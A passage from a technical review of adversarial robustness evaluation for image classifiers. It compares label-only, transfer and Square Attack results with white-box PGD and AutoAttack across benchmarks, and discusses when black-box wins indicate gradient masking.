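using Euclidean lengths on two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks. DeepFool needed a length of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, for a gain of about 17. The gains for HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and a third label-only attack, GeoDA, were generally lower and rose with the number of queries.

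A lower gain doesn't mean that the label-only attack finds smaller changes. Consider these invented lengths:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.2 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Label-only | 1.2 | 7.2 | 6 |

The label-only attack's gain is only a third of the white-box attack's because its change on the ordinary network was already six times as long as necessary. On the trained network, it needs a change twice as long as the white-box attack does. If the change is limited to a length of 4, the white-box attack breaks the trained network and the label-only attack fails. With a limit of 1.5, both attacks break the ordinary network and neither breaks the trained one.

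In general, if $W$ and $L$ are the lengths for the white-box and label-only attacks,

$$\frac{\eta_L}{\eta_W}=\frac{L_{\text{trained}}/W_{\text{trained}}}{L_{\text{ordinary}}/W_{\text{ordinary}}} .$$

A ratio below 1 means that the label-only attack falls behind by a smaller factor on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, though it could still be behind on both.

The gain also depends on the query limit. Label-only attacks start from a distant random image, so after a few queries the length of the perturbation may reflect the starting point more than the network, which keeps the gain low. With more queries, the attack approaches the nearby boundary of the ordinary network and the gain rises. Rahmati and colleagues observed this rise and interpreted it as a sign that adversarial training helps less when the attacker has less information, but it could equally occur because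 the attacks with few queries had not finished.

Rahmati and colleagues plot the label-only lengths without stating their values, but HopSkipJump's original tests allow a rough check. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, its median change had a length of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Rahmati and colleagues report that, at any given query budget, attacks needed longer changes on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. If the two papers measure length in the same way, HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries therefore needed a length of more than 9.75 on the trained network, compared with DeepFool's 3.618. To match DeepFool with 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes could be at most about 1.6 times as long on the trained network as on the ordinary one, and with 20,000 queries at most about 4.3 times as long. The papers used different images, so these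 thresholds are approximate.

Their results do support the narrower claim that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter and so easier to follow. GeoDA, which assumes a flat boundary, performed about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but found much smaller changes than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained one. White-box attacks benefit too. DeepFool needed a median of 2 iterations on the adversarially trained network and 4 on the ordinary one, and the scores changed more linearly along its path, which is some evidence against gradient masking on the adversarially trained network.

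### Recent label-only attacks

Newer attacks mostly improve on the way RayS starts. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, study targeted attacks, in which the network must predict a particular wrong class. They take an image of that class, record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than in the original image, and use those signs as a starting direction. They generate many varied directions this way, test each with one query and then run the RayS search. On ordinary ImageNet images, a direction from the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a direction from another class.

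Yuan and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than five other label-only attacks against networks defended by adversarial training and TRADES, at each of four query limits from 500 to 5,000. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the image's frequency content to choose a starting direction without any queries. They report better results than earlier label-only attacks, including on adversarially trained networks.

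These comparisons rank label-only attacks against one another, so they don't show whether PGD has missed anything. A test for gradient masking would run a white-box attack on the same images, with the same threat set and any wrong class allowed, and count the images that only the label-only attack breaks. It would also need more queries, since even 5,000 is an eighth of what Chen and Gu allowed RayS. In a broader comparison, *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that even advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarially trained models. This gives little reason to expect label-only attacks to overtake PGD on standard networks.

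More information doesn't always produce a stronger attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, adapted Square Attack to a setting where the attacker sees only the few highest scores. The adapted attack beat earlier attacks for that setting but was weaker than the best attacks that see only the label.

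## Transfer attacks in contests and benchmarks

PGD-trained networks have resisted transfer attacks much better than white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on a surrogate network, so resistance is stronger evidence of robustness when the surrogate closely resembles the target.

### How a perturbation carries over

Suppose the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Suppose also that the target's loss is roughly linear within the threat set, with slope $g_i$ for pixel $i$. Where the two networks agree on the sign, the target's loss rises by $\epsilon|g_i|$, and where they disagree it falls by the same amount. If the pixels with matching signs account for a share $q$ of the total $\sum_i|g_i|$, then

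$$\text{rise in the target's loss}=(2q-1)\,\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

A white-box attacker has $q=1$. With an unrelated surrogate, $q$ is about 0.5 and the loss hardly changes.

A surrogate that matches the target poorly can still fool an ordinary network. As an invented example, suppose that a white-box step could raise the loss by 50 on an ordinary network but only 5 on a robust one, and that a rise of 3 changes either network's prediction. A surrogate with $q=0.6$ would raise the loss by 10 on the ordinary network and 1 on the robust one, so it would fool only the ordinary network. Fooling the robust network would require a $q$ of at least 0.8.

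Real attacks take many steps, so the two networks' gradients also have to be similar away from the original image. Mądry and colleagues compared pairs of MNIST networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Gradients were somewhat correlated between two normally trained networks and much less correlated between two FGSM-trained networks. Along the path from the original image to the altered one, the second network's loss began to rise later and rose less in the FGSM-trained pair than in the normally trained pair.

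*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two common ways to make a surrogate resemble its target. The attacker can train the surrogate on the original labels, or first relabel the training images with the target's predictions. The second method needs queries to the target, but it should bring the surrogate's decisions closer to the target's. None of the nine defences tested in the paper was plain PGD training. For PGD-trained targets, the evidence suggests a third way to increase the resemblance, which is to train the surrogate adversarially too.

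### Transfer between CIFAR-10 networks

Mądry and colleagues trained small and wide CIFAR-10 networks separately on unaltered images, FGSM images and PGD images. They then attacked every combination of surrogate and target with seven steps of PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the wide networks against attacks from wide surrogates with different initial weights.

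| Target | No attack | White-box PGD | Ordinary surrogate | FGSM-trained surrogate | PGD-trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 79.7 |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| PGD-trained | 87.3 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 64.2 |

White-box PGD lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 37.3 points. Transferred examples made with the same attack on an independently trained robust copy lowered it by 23.1 points (62% as much), and those made on an ordinary copy lowered it by 1.3 points (3% as much). Other attack settings gave similar results. The strongest white-box attack used 20 steps and left 45.8% accuracy, while the strongest attack transferred from the ordinary copy, a single FGSM step, left 85.6%.

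Matching the surrogate's size to the target's also helps the attacker, but less than matching its training method. The wide PGD-trained network kept 72.1% accuracy when the surrogate was the small PGD-trained network, about 8 points more than when the surrogate was a wide PGD-trained one. Replacing the wide PGD-trained surrogate with an ordinarily trained one of the same size raised the target's accuracy by almost 22 points.

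The choice of loss matters more for transfer than for a white-box attack. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss left 46.8% accuracy in the white-box test, close to the best result, but 78.7% when transferred from the robust copy. This loss probably transfers poorly because it stops improving once a wrong class leads by a set amount, so the altered image may lie just past the surrogate's decision boundary but just short of the target's. On MNIST, requiring a larger lead lowered accuracy under transfer from 97.0% to 96.4%, which is consistent with this explanation.

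Transfer attacks were somewhat stronger than white-box attacks on the ordinary network in the table. White-box PGD left it with 4.1% accuracy, and transfer from a second ordinary copy left 0.0%. With a single FGSM step, the figures were 32.7% and 21.3%. Perhaps the cross-entropy gradient vanished on images that the target classified very confidently, and the copy was less confident about some of them. On the PGD-trained networks, every transfer attack in these tests was weaker than white-box PGD.

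### MNIST and the black-box leaderboard

On MNIST, the strongest white-box attack that Mądry and colleagues ran reduced their adversarially trained network's accuracy to 89.3%, while the strongest transfer attack reduced it to 95.4%. The transfer attack was a single FGSM step computed on a network of a different design. It was slightly stronger than a white-box FGSM step, which left 95.6% accuracy, but this shows only that a single step is weak against this network.

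Extra computation helped the white-box attacker much more than the transfer attacker. Going from one 40-step run to 20 runs of 100 steps lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in the white-box test and by 0.3 points when the attacker used an independent robust copy. A white-box attacker can check every restart against the target and keep any success, while a transfer attacker has to choose one result without seeing the target's response.

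The first stage of the public MNIST contest, from June to October 2017, was for transfer attacks only. Madry and colleagues gave entrants an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one to use as surrogates. The next table shows how many images each attack broke, compared with the 1,053 that the best white-box entry later broke.

| Transfer attack | Robust accuracy | Images broken | Relative to 1,053 |
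|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 92.76% | 577 | 55% |
| PGD on three PGD-trained copies | 93.54% | 499 | 47% |
| FGSM with margin loss, on a network of another design | 94.36% | 417 | 40% |
| FGSM with margin loss, on the ordinary public network | 96.08% | 245 | 23% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, on the ordinary public network | 96.81% | 172 | 16% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, on the PGD-trained public network | 97.79% | 74 | 7% |

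The winning entry, AdvGAN, trains a separate network to generate the perturbations. It caused 24 fewer misclassifications than one run of white-box PGD and 314 fewer than PGD with 50 restarts. The transfer contest lasted less than four months, while white-box entrants had about four and a half years, so newer transfer attacks might narrow the gap. But the white-box leaderboard already included restarted PGD when it opened in November 2017.

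The PGD-trained public network was the worst surrogate in the table, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Its threshold filters, which the secret network also has, may be responsible, because an attack that stalls on the surrogate has little to transfer. Attacks using three robust copies succeeded on almost seven times as many images as attacks using the single public network, perhaps because a pixel with no gradient in one copy had a gradient in another.

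This explanation is uncertain, because robust surrogates did better in the other MNIST tests, where PGD on an independently trained robust copy reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 96.0%, a loss of 280 images. Still, the leaderboard suggests a problem with using transfer to detect gradient masking. A surrogate trained in the same way as the target resembles it more closely, but it may also have the same misleading gradients.

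### A benchmark of black-box attacks on ImageNet

Most newer transfer attacks come from research on ordinary networks. In the version of *RobustBlack* revised in February 2026, Djilani and colleagues tested them on adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and $\epsilon=4/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their first experiment compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under 13 attacks:

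- Nine pure transfer attacks used one ordinary surrogate. Some of them average gradients over transformed images or carry momentum between steps. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks many of the resulting versions, and Ghost randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections.
- Two hybrid attacks combined surrogates with queries. BASES adjusts the weights of ten surrogates according to the target's response. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on four surrogates, then searches the generator's inputs by querying the target.
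- Square Attack used scores and SignFlip used labels, with 1,000 queries each. SignFlip shrinks a successful perturbation and flips random signs in it.

The abstract mentions 13 attacks and eight defences, but the main comparison adds a fourteenth attack, SGM, and covers nine networks. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the nine networks. Swin-L, a large transformer, was the most robust network on the leaderboard.

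| Attack | Needs from the target | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | gradients | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Square Attack | scores | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| TREMBA | queries | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| BASES | queries | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| LGV | nothing | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| TI-FGSM | nothing | 2.81 | 1.14 |

These rates are probably shares of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, although Djilani and colleagues define the success rate over all test images. AutoAttack leaves the ResNet-50 with 34.96% robust accuracy. If it had also succeeded on 43.84% of all images, the network's accuracy on unaltered images would be at least 78.8%. That is far too high for adversarial training of this kind, as Engstrom's comparable network had 63.4%.

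No pure transfer attack succeeded on more than 2.92% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 90.11%, TREMBA on 89.56% and BASES on 81.08%. Quadrupling the computation raised TREMBA's success rate on the adversarially trained network to only 5.24% and slightly lowered that of BASES, to 2.56%. BASES used the extra computation for more PGD steps on the surrogates, which may fit the perturbation more closely to them without making it more effective on the target.

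Square Attack's 16.05% success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is clearly at $\epsilon=4/255$. Djilani and colleagues also contrast 79.04% on the ordinary network with 16.06% on the adversarially trained one, without stating the perturbation size. Elsewhere they give 79% as Square Attack's result at $16/255$ with twice as many queries. The two rates may therefore come from different perturbation sizes, so the drop between them is not a reliable measure of the effect of adversarial training.

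Square Attack was also limited to 1,000 queries, a fifth of its usual budget in AutoAttack. Its success rate on the ResNet-50 was 37% of AutoAttack's. In Croce and Hein's test of Engstrom's ImageNet network, Square Attack with 5,000 queries broke 46% as many images as the full ensemble. The networks differ, but more queries would probably have narrowed the gap with AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 without closing it.

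These results also extend the evidence on Square Attack to a transformer, Swin-L, where its success rate was 8.65%. The rate was 8.56% on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of about the same size with almost the same AutoAttack result. Square Attack may therefore depend less on convolutional filters than the argument for square perturbations suggests.

Square Attack was slightly less successful relative to AutoAttack on the newer defences. Its success rate was 41% of AutoAttack's on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the least robust network, and 33% on Swin-L. If masked gradients explained the newer defences' higher AutoAttack results, this ratio should have risen. The drop is only modest evidence that the improvement is real, because a 1,000-query search could miss many hidden adversarial examples.

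### Robust surrogates

The ImageNet tests described so far used ordinary networks as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues repeated 11 of the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. Attacks with a single surrogate used a WideResNet-101-2 in both conditions, so only its training changed. For attacks with several surrogates, they added Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with ordinary surrogates first and robust surrogates second.

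| Target | Ghost | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36 → 17.95 | 87.39 → 81.34 | 81.08 → 17.94 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 1.13 → 14.15 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 2.36 → 11.95 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.48 → 9.23 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 1.16 → 12.02 |
| Swin-L | 0.53 → 8.16 | 1.10 → 1.57 | 1.26 → 12.55 |

Robust surrogates made BASES about ten times as successful on Swin-L. Its success rate of 12.55% was higher than Square Attack's 8.65% but less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. The similarity between Swin-B and Swin-L can't explain the whole gain, because BASES did nearly as well on ConvNeXt-L and the ResNet-18.

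Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised attack success by about 6.5 percentage points on average across all 11 attacks and four robust targets. They give the figure as 6.42 in one place and 6.49 in another, and their detailed results average 6.46. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success by an average of 35.19 points.

LGV gained almost nothing from the robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found out why by attacking the versions of the surrogate that LGV had produced. LGV's extra training had reduced their robust accuracy to 0%, while Ghost's versions kept 51.54% on average. This makes LGV an accidental control, since both methods started from the same network, but only Ghost's surrogates were still robust when the attack began, and only Ghost's success rose sharply on robust targets.

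Gradient similarity fits this pattern. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the robust networks differed greatly in design and size.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) reached the same conclusion about matching in a larger study, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which ran nine transfer attacks with 181 networks, at $\epsilon=8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.61 points more than undefended surrogates did on CIFAR-10, and by 1.71 points more on ImageNet. As long as the surrogate was defended, its robustness under AutoAttack mattered little. They estimate that tests using only undefended surrogates can understate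 the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Some studies report much stronger transfer, but they allow larger changes. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), ordinary surrogates left adversarially trained ImageNet networks with 48.09% accuracy at $\epsilon=16/255$, and robust surrogates lowered it further. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that changes this large can lower accuracy simply by degrading the image, even if the networks have no adversarial directions in common. They recommend using 4/255 or attacks that must produce a chosen wrong class. They also count only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly. Under these rules, they still found that transfer between robust networks of different designs could be stronger than transfer between a robust and an ordinary network of the same design.

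### A defence with an ordinary network inside

One of the nine networks in *RobustBlack* combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L. AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of images against this mixture, its lowest rate on any of the networks. However, BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.77% of images against the mixture, compared with 1.26% against Swin-L alone and 2.83% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. With the ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as surrogate, eight of the nine single-surrogate attacks also succeeded more often against the mixture than against the ResNet-18, the least robust network under AutoAttack.

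Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture was easier to attack because of its ordinary half, which attacks computed on ordinary networks are likely to fool. The results with robust surrogates support this. When BASES used them, it succeeded on 11.77% of images against the mixture and 12.55% against Swin-L, so the mixture was no longer the easier target.

The ranking under AutoAttack is therefore a poor guide to how this network compares with others under transfer. AutoAttack was still the stronger attack on the mixture, breaking more than five times as many images as the best transfer attack with ordinary surrogates and about twice as many as the best one with robust surrogates. Transfer could have broken some images that AutoAttack missed, but Djilani and colleagues report each attack's success rate and not the overlap.

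### When a failed transfer attack is informative

Low transfer is a weak sign of robustness because the wrong surrogate can fail on a network that has no robustness at all. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network is a clear case. White-box PGD broke it on every image, yet it kept 71.6% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues attacked it from the wide PGD-trained surrogate. The PGD-trained network kept only 64.2% against the same kind of surrogate. A researcher who ran just this test would have ranked the network with no robustness above the one with 50%. (In the single-step case, transfer attacks do beat white-box attacks on FGSM-trained networks.)

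Masked gradients in the target don't stop a transfer attack, because the attacker never uses them. But the attack needs a surrogate whose adversarial examples lie in the same directions as the target's. If the surrogate is too different, the attack fails whether the target is robust or only has masked gradients.

One way to judge a surrogate is to divide the transfer attack's success rate on a target by a white-box attack's success rate on the same target. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to compare targets with different levels of robustness. In the CIFAR-10 tests on the PGD-trained network, the corresponding ratio is 0.62 for the robust surrogate and 0.03 for the ordinary one. A ratio above 1 would mean that the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples.

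The ratio also gives a rough idea of how many hidden adversarial examples a transfer test could detect. Suppose PGD misses 500 vulnerable images on a target. If transfer works as well on these as it did on the images PGD broke, the robust surrogate would expose about 310 of them and the ordinary one about 15. The estimate for the robust surrogate is probably optimistic, because if PGD misses an image due to a flat loss, a surrogate trained in the same way may have a flat loss around that image too.

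A tester can reduce this risk by using an attack other than PGD on the surrogate. Square Attack fooled the MNIST challenge network on images where PGD with restarts had failed, so transferring Square Attack examples from several robust copies would be a more demanding test than transferring PGD examples.

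## Models whose gradients are known to mislead

If a black-box attack beats PGD on a network, many researchers take that as proof that the network masks its gradients, and if it loses, as a sign that the gradients are sound. Researchers can test both inferences on defences that looked robust until someone found a stronger attack, because for those networks we know, at least roughly, how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

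### The rule and the other signs

Athalye and colleagues wrote that black-box attacks often do better than white-box ones against a defence that masks its gradients. Researchers usually use the converse, inferring that a defence masks its gradients when a black-box attack does better. This doesn't follow, because a white-box attack can also do worse for other reasons, such as an unsuitable loss. Black-box attacks may also do worse on some networks with masked gradients, since the original claim is only that they often do better.

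Of the other signs on their list, the clearest is an attack without any size limit that still fails. They also describe three ways in which a defence's design can spoil gradients, each with its own repair:

- Shattered gradients come from a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical instability. The attacker runs the network normally but substitutes the derivative of a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
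- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from very deep computations, for example when a defence runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues used adapted gradient attacks to reduce the accuracy of six of the seven masked defences in their study to 9% or less, and that of the other to 55%. A white-box attack can therefore still succeed against a model with masked gradients, but the attacker has to compute more useful gradients.

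### Training on single-step attacks

Training on single-step attacks can mask gradients without any unusual component in the network. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why. The training loss is low at the point $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ that a single step reaches, and a flexible network $h$ can achieve this in two ways:

$$L(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}),y)\approx\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),y)\approx 0
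\quad\text{or}\quad
L(h(x_{\text{FGSM}}),y)\ll\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),y).$$

The whole threat set is safe on the left, while the network on the right has learned to direct the attack to a harmless point even though dangerous points remain in the set.

Tramèr and colleagues found the harmful solution in an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that an earlier group had trained on single-step attacks. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

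The average gradient was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss around the images was not flat, but it curved so sharply that the gradient was a poor guide even a short distance away. A small random step before the gradient step was enough to escape this region and made the single-step attack much stronger.

Transfer attacks also exposed the weakness. The trained network resisted single steps along its own gradient, but perturbations computed on undefended networks often fooled it. The group that trained it had expected it to resist black-box attackers because multi-step examples transferred poorly between networks, but single-step examples transfer better.

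The black-box win correctly signalled a problem here, but ordinary multi-step PGD also broke the network. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran both kinds of test on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an attack size of 8/255. The network in the second row had undergone "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden collapse into the harmful solution during training.

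| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| FGSM, 8/255, after collapse | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |

SPSA beats FGSM by 71 points on the collapsed network but is still weaker than PGD, so a black-box attack that beats a one-step attack reveals little that PGD wouldn't. The network trained at 16/255 was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that such networks cause the attack to produce images that are easy to classify.

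Single-step training doesn't have to produce misleading gradients. In an update to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues point to later work by Wong's group, which started each single step from a random point, tuned the step size and stopped training early. On the resulting CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 45.90% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 43.22% under targeted Auto-PGD and 53.32% under Square Attack. Both gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did, as is usual for a PGD-trained network.

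### Two defences that Square Attack exposed

Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Others had broken both methods using up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues then attacked networks trained with each method using a single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, at $\epsilon=0.3$ on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

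| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6 | 5.0 | 37.3 | 65.7 | 2.6 |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 7.2 |

On the MNIST network trained with logit pairing, Square Attack lowered accuracy by 56.3 points more than one run of PGD. The gradients were still usable from the right starting points, since PGD with 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy to 4.1%. Gradients were also usable from the right starting points on the MNIST challenge network, where the gap between Square Attack and restarted PGD was far smaller.

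Whether the test worked depended on the choice of black-box attack. SignHunter left 62.1% accuracy on the same network, almost the same as PGD. A researcher who used SignHunter as the independent check would have concluded that the PGD estimate was accurate, when PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least 58 percentage points.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's k-winners-take-all network for CIFAR-10 has shattered gradients. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, making the scores jump in a way the gradient doesn't reflect. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under its targeted version and 20.44% under Square Attack. FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the nearest decision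 boundary, didn't break any images.

The robust accuracy measured by the standard Square Attack run was also much too high. With ten restarts and 10,000 queries per run, the attack left only 8.0% robust accuracy on a sample of 500 images. Square Attack's win still correctly showed that the gradients were misleading.

While comparing step sizes for PGD, Croce and Hein noticed a warning sign that takes less computation to check. A step of $2\epsilon$ is much too large for most networks and gives clearly worse results than smaller steps, but on a few defences it worked best. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, such a step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so PGD jumps between extreme points much as Square Attack does. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. If PGD improves with steps this large, the local gradient is probably misleading.

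### The rule on 28 CIFAR-10 networks

Logit pairing and k-winners-take-all are well-known successes for Square Attack, so they may overstate its effectiveness. Croce and Hein's main results include 28 CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, both sound and weak. Square Attack reduced accuracy further than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven of these networks, and further than targeted Auto-PGD on one.

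Judging the rule requires knowing where the gradient attack failed. A reasonable criterion is that cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy at least 10 percentage points higher than the full ensemble did. Nine networks meet it. Two come from Pang's group, which replaced the usual training loss, and two from Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs labels as well as images. All figures are percentages.

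| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Auto-PGD, targeted | Full ensemble | Square Attack beats cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, no adversarial training | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| Bilateral training, network A | 69.62 | 66.77 | 29.73 | 26.93 | yes |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 47.99 | 41.16 | 40.22 | yes |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 66.88 | 37.54 | 36.45 | yes |
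| Bilateral training, network B | 59.09 | 64.22 | 33.61 | 29.35 | no |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 59.12 | 37.29 | 36.64 | yes |
| Sensible training (Kim and Wang) | 56.64 | 61.30 | 35.93 | 34.22 | no |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 20.44 | 32.34 | 18.50 | yes |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 57.07 | 49.73 | 43.50 | 43.48 | yes |

Square Attack won on seven of the nine networks whose robustness cross-entropy Auto-PGD seriously overestimated. On the other 19, Auto-PGD's estimate was at most 8.68 points above the ensemble's, and Square Attack never won. In this sample, then, a Square Attack win always indicated a serious overestimate, but the lack of a win did not rule one out.

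The two missed cases look ordinary. Square Attack was 4.66 points weaker than cross-entropy Auto-PGD on Kim and Wang's network, which most researchers would find reassuring. The gap was similar on the TRADES network, at 4.15 points, but cross-entropy overstated robustness by only about 2 points there, compared with 22.42 points on Kim and Wang's network. The two bilateral networks come from the same paper and have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, yet Square Attack beat cross-entropy Auto-PGD on only one of them.

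Croce and Hein's step-size comparison is a reason for caution about Kim and Wang's network. With the cross-entropy loss, fixed-step PGD clearly beat Auto-PGD on this network, in line with the pattern Croce and Hein saw for steps of $2\epsilon$.

A better loss usually made the gradient attack effective. On six of the seven networks where Square Attack won, targeted Auto-PGD came within 2.8 points of the full ensemble. The exception is k-winners-take-all, whose gradients are uninformative with any loss. On Atzmon's network, rounding makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and the scale-free loss avoids that problem.

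Gradients could also find adversarial examples for the three defences that RayS exposed, if the attacker targeted the right class. RayS, a label-only attack, left between 42.5% and 46.9% accuracy on them, far less than PGD did. Targeted Auto-PGD left less than 38% on each, while the untargeted version left between 48% and 50%. The RayS and Auto-PGD results come from different samples, but the gap between RayS and targeted Auto-PGD is too large for that to matter.

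Changing the loss is therefore a good test by itself. Switching from cross-entropy to the targeted loss lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on eight of the nine weak networks and on none of the other 19. The exception was k-winners-take-all, which Square Attack detected. These counts somewhat overstate how well both tests work, because the ensemble is built from the same attacks. A network that resisted all four attacks would count as sound even if it had no robustness.

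### Large losses and small wins

Square Attack can also fail badly where gradient attacks work well. Chan's group regularised a network's gradients, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy from 93.79% to 2.06%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 71.43%. On a network from Pang's group, tested at $\epsilon=0.02$, accuracy was 0.18% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 88.55% under Square Attack. Someone who ran only Square Attack would have thought these networks more robust than any PGD-trained one. Square Attack is expected to be weaker than a gradient attack on a robust network, but it can also be weaker on a network with no robustness.

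A small win for a gradient-free attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD on Huan Zhang's MNIST network, so the gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples. But the defence was not broken, because the network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%.

Small samples can make a gradient-free attack look stronger than PGD by chance. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 16/255, Gomes found 36.0% accuracy under SPSA and 38.0% under PGD. The SPSA figures are all whole percentages and the PGD figures come in half points, which suggests 100 images for SPSA and 200 for PGD. With 100 images, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so SPSA's 2-point advantage is well within sampling error.

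### Why queries fail on randomised networks

Random components in a model interfere with black-box attacks as well as gradients. Square Attack keeps a change if the correct class's margin falls. Suppose a useful change lowers the margin by 0.1, but each reading of the margin has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attack compares one reading before the change with one after, it keeps the useful change only 56% of the time, and it keeps a change that raises the margin by the same amount 44% of the time.

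Averaging 20 readings raises the 56% to 74%, and reaching 95% would take about 135 readings per comparison. If the attack stores the lowest margin it has seen, a reading that is low by chance will also make it reject real improvements afterwards. Gradient attacks tolerate noise better because each step combines information about all the pixels, and errors in separate steps partly cancel.

Croce and Hein adapted both kinds of attack to randomised defences. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step. Square Attack averaged 20 outputs per comparison and, because of the extra computation, made only 1,000 comparisons instead of 5,000. On an ensemble of five noisy networks from Wang, Shi and Osher, accuracy was 82.39% without an attack, 48.81% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 78.61% under Square Attack. The shorter run explains part of the 29.8-point gap between the attacks, but the gap was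 under 10 points on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

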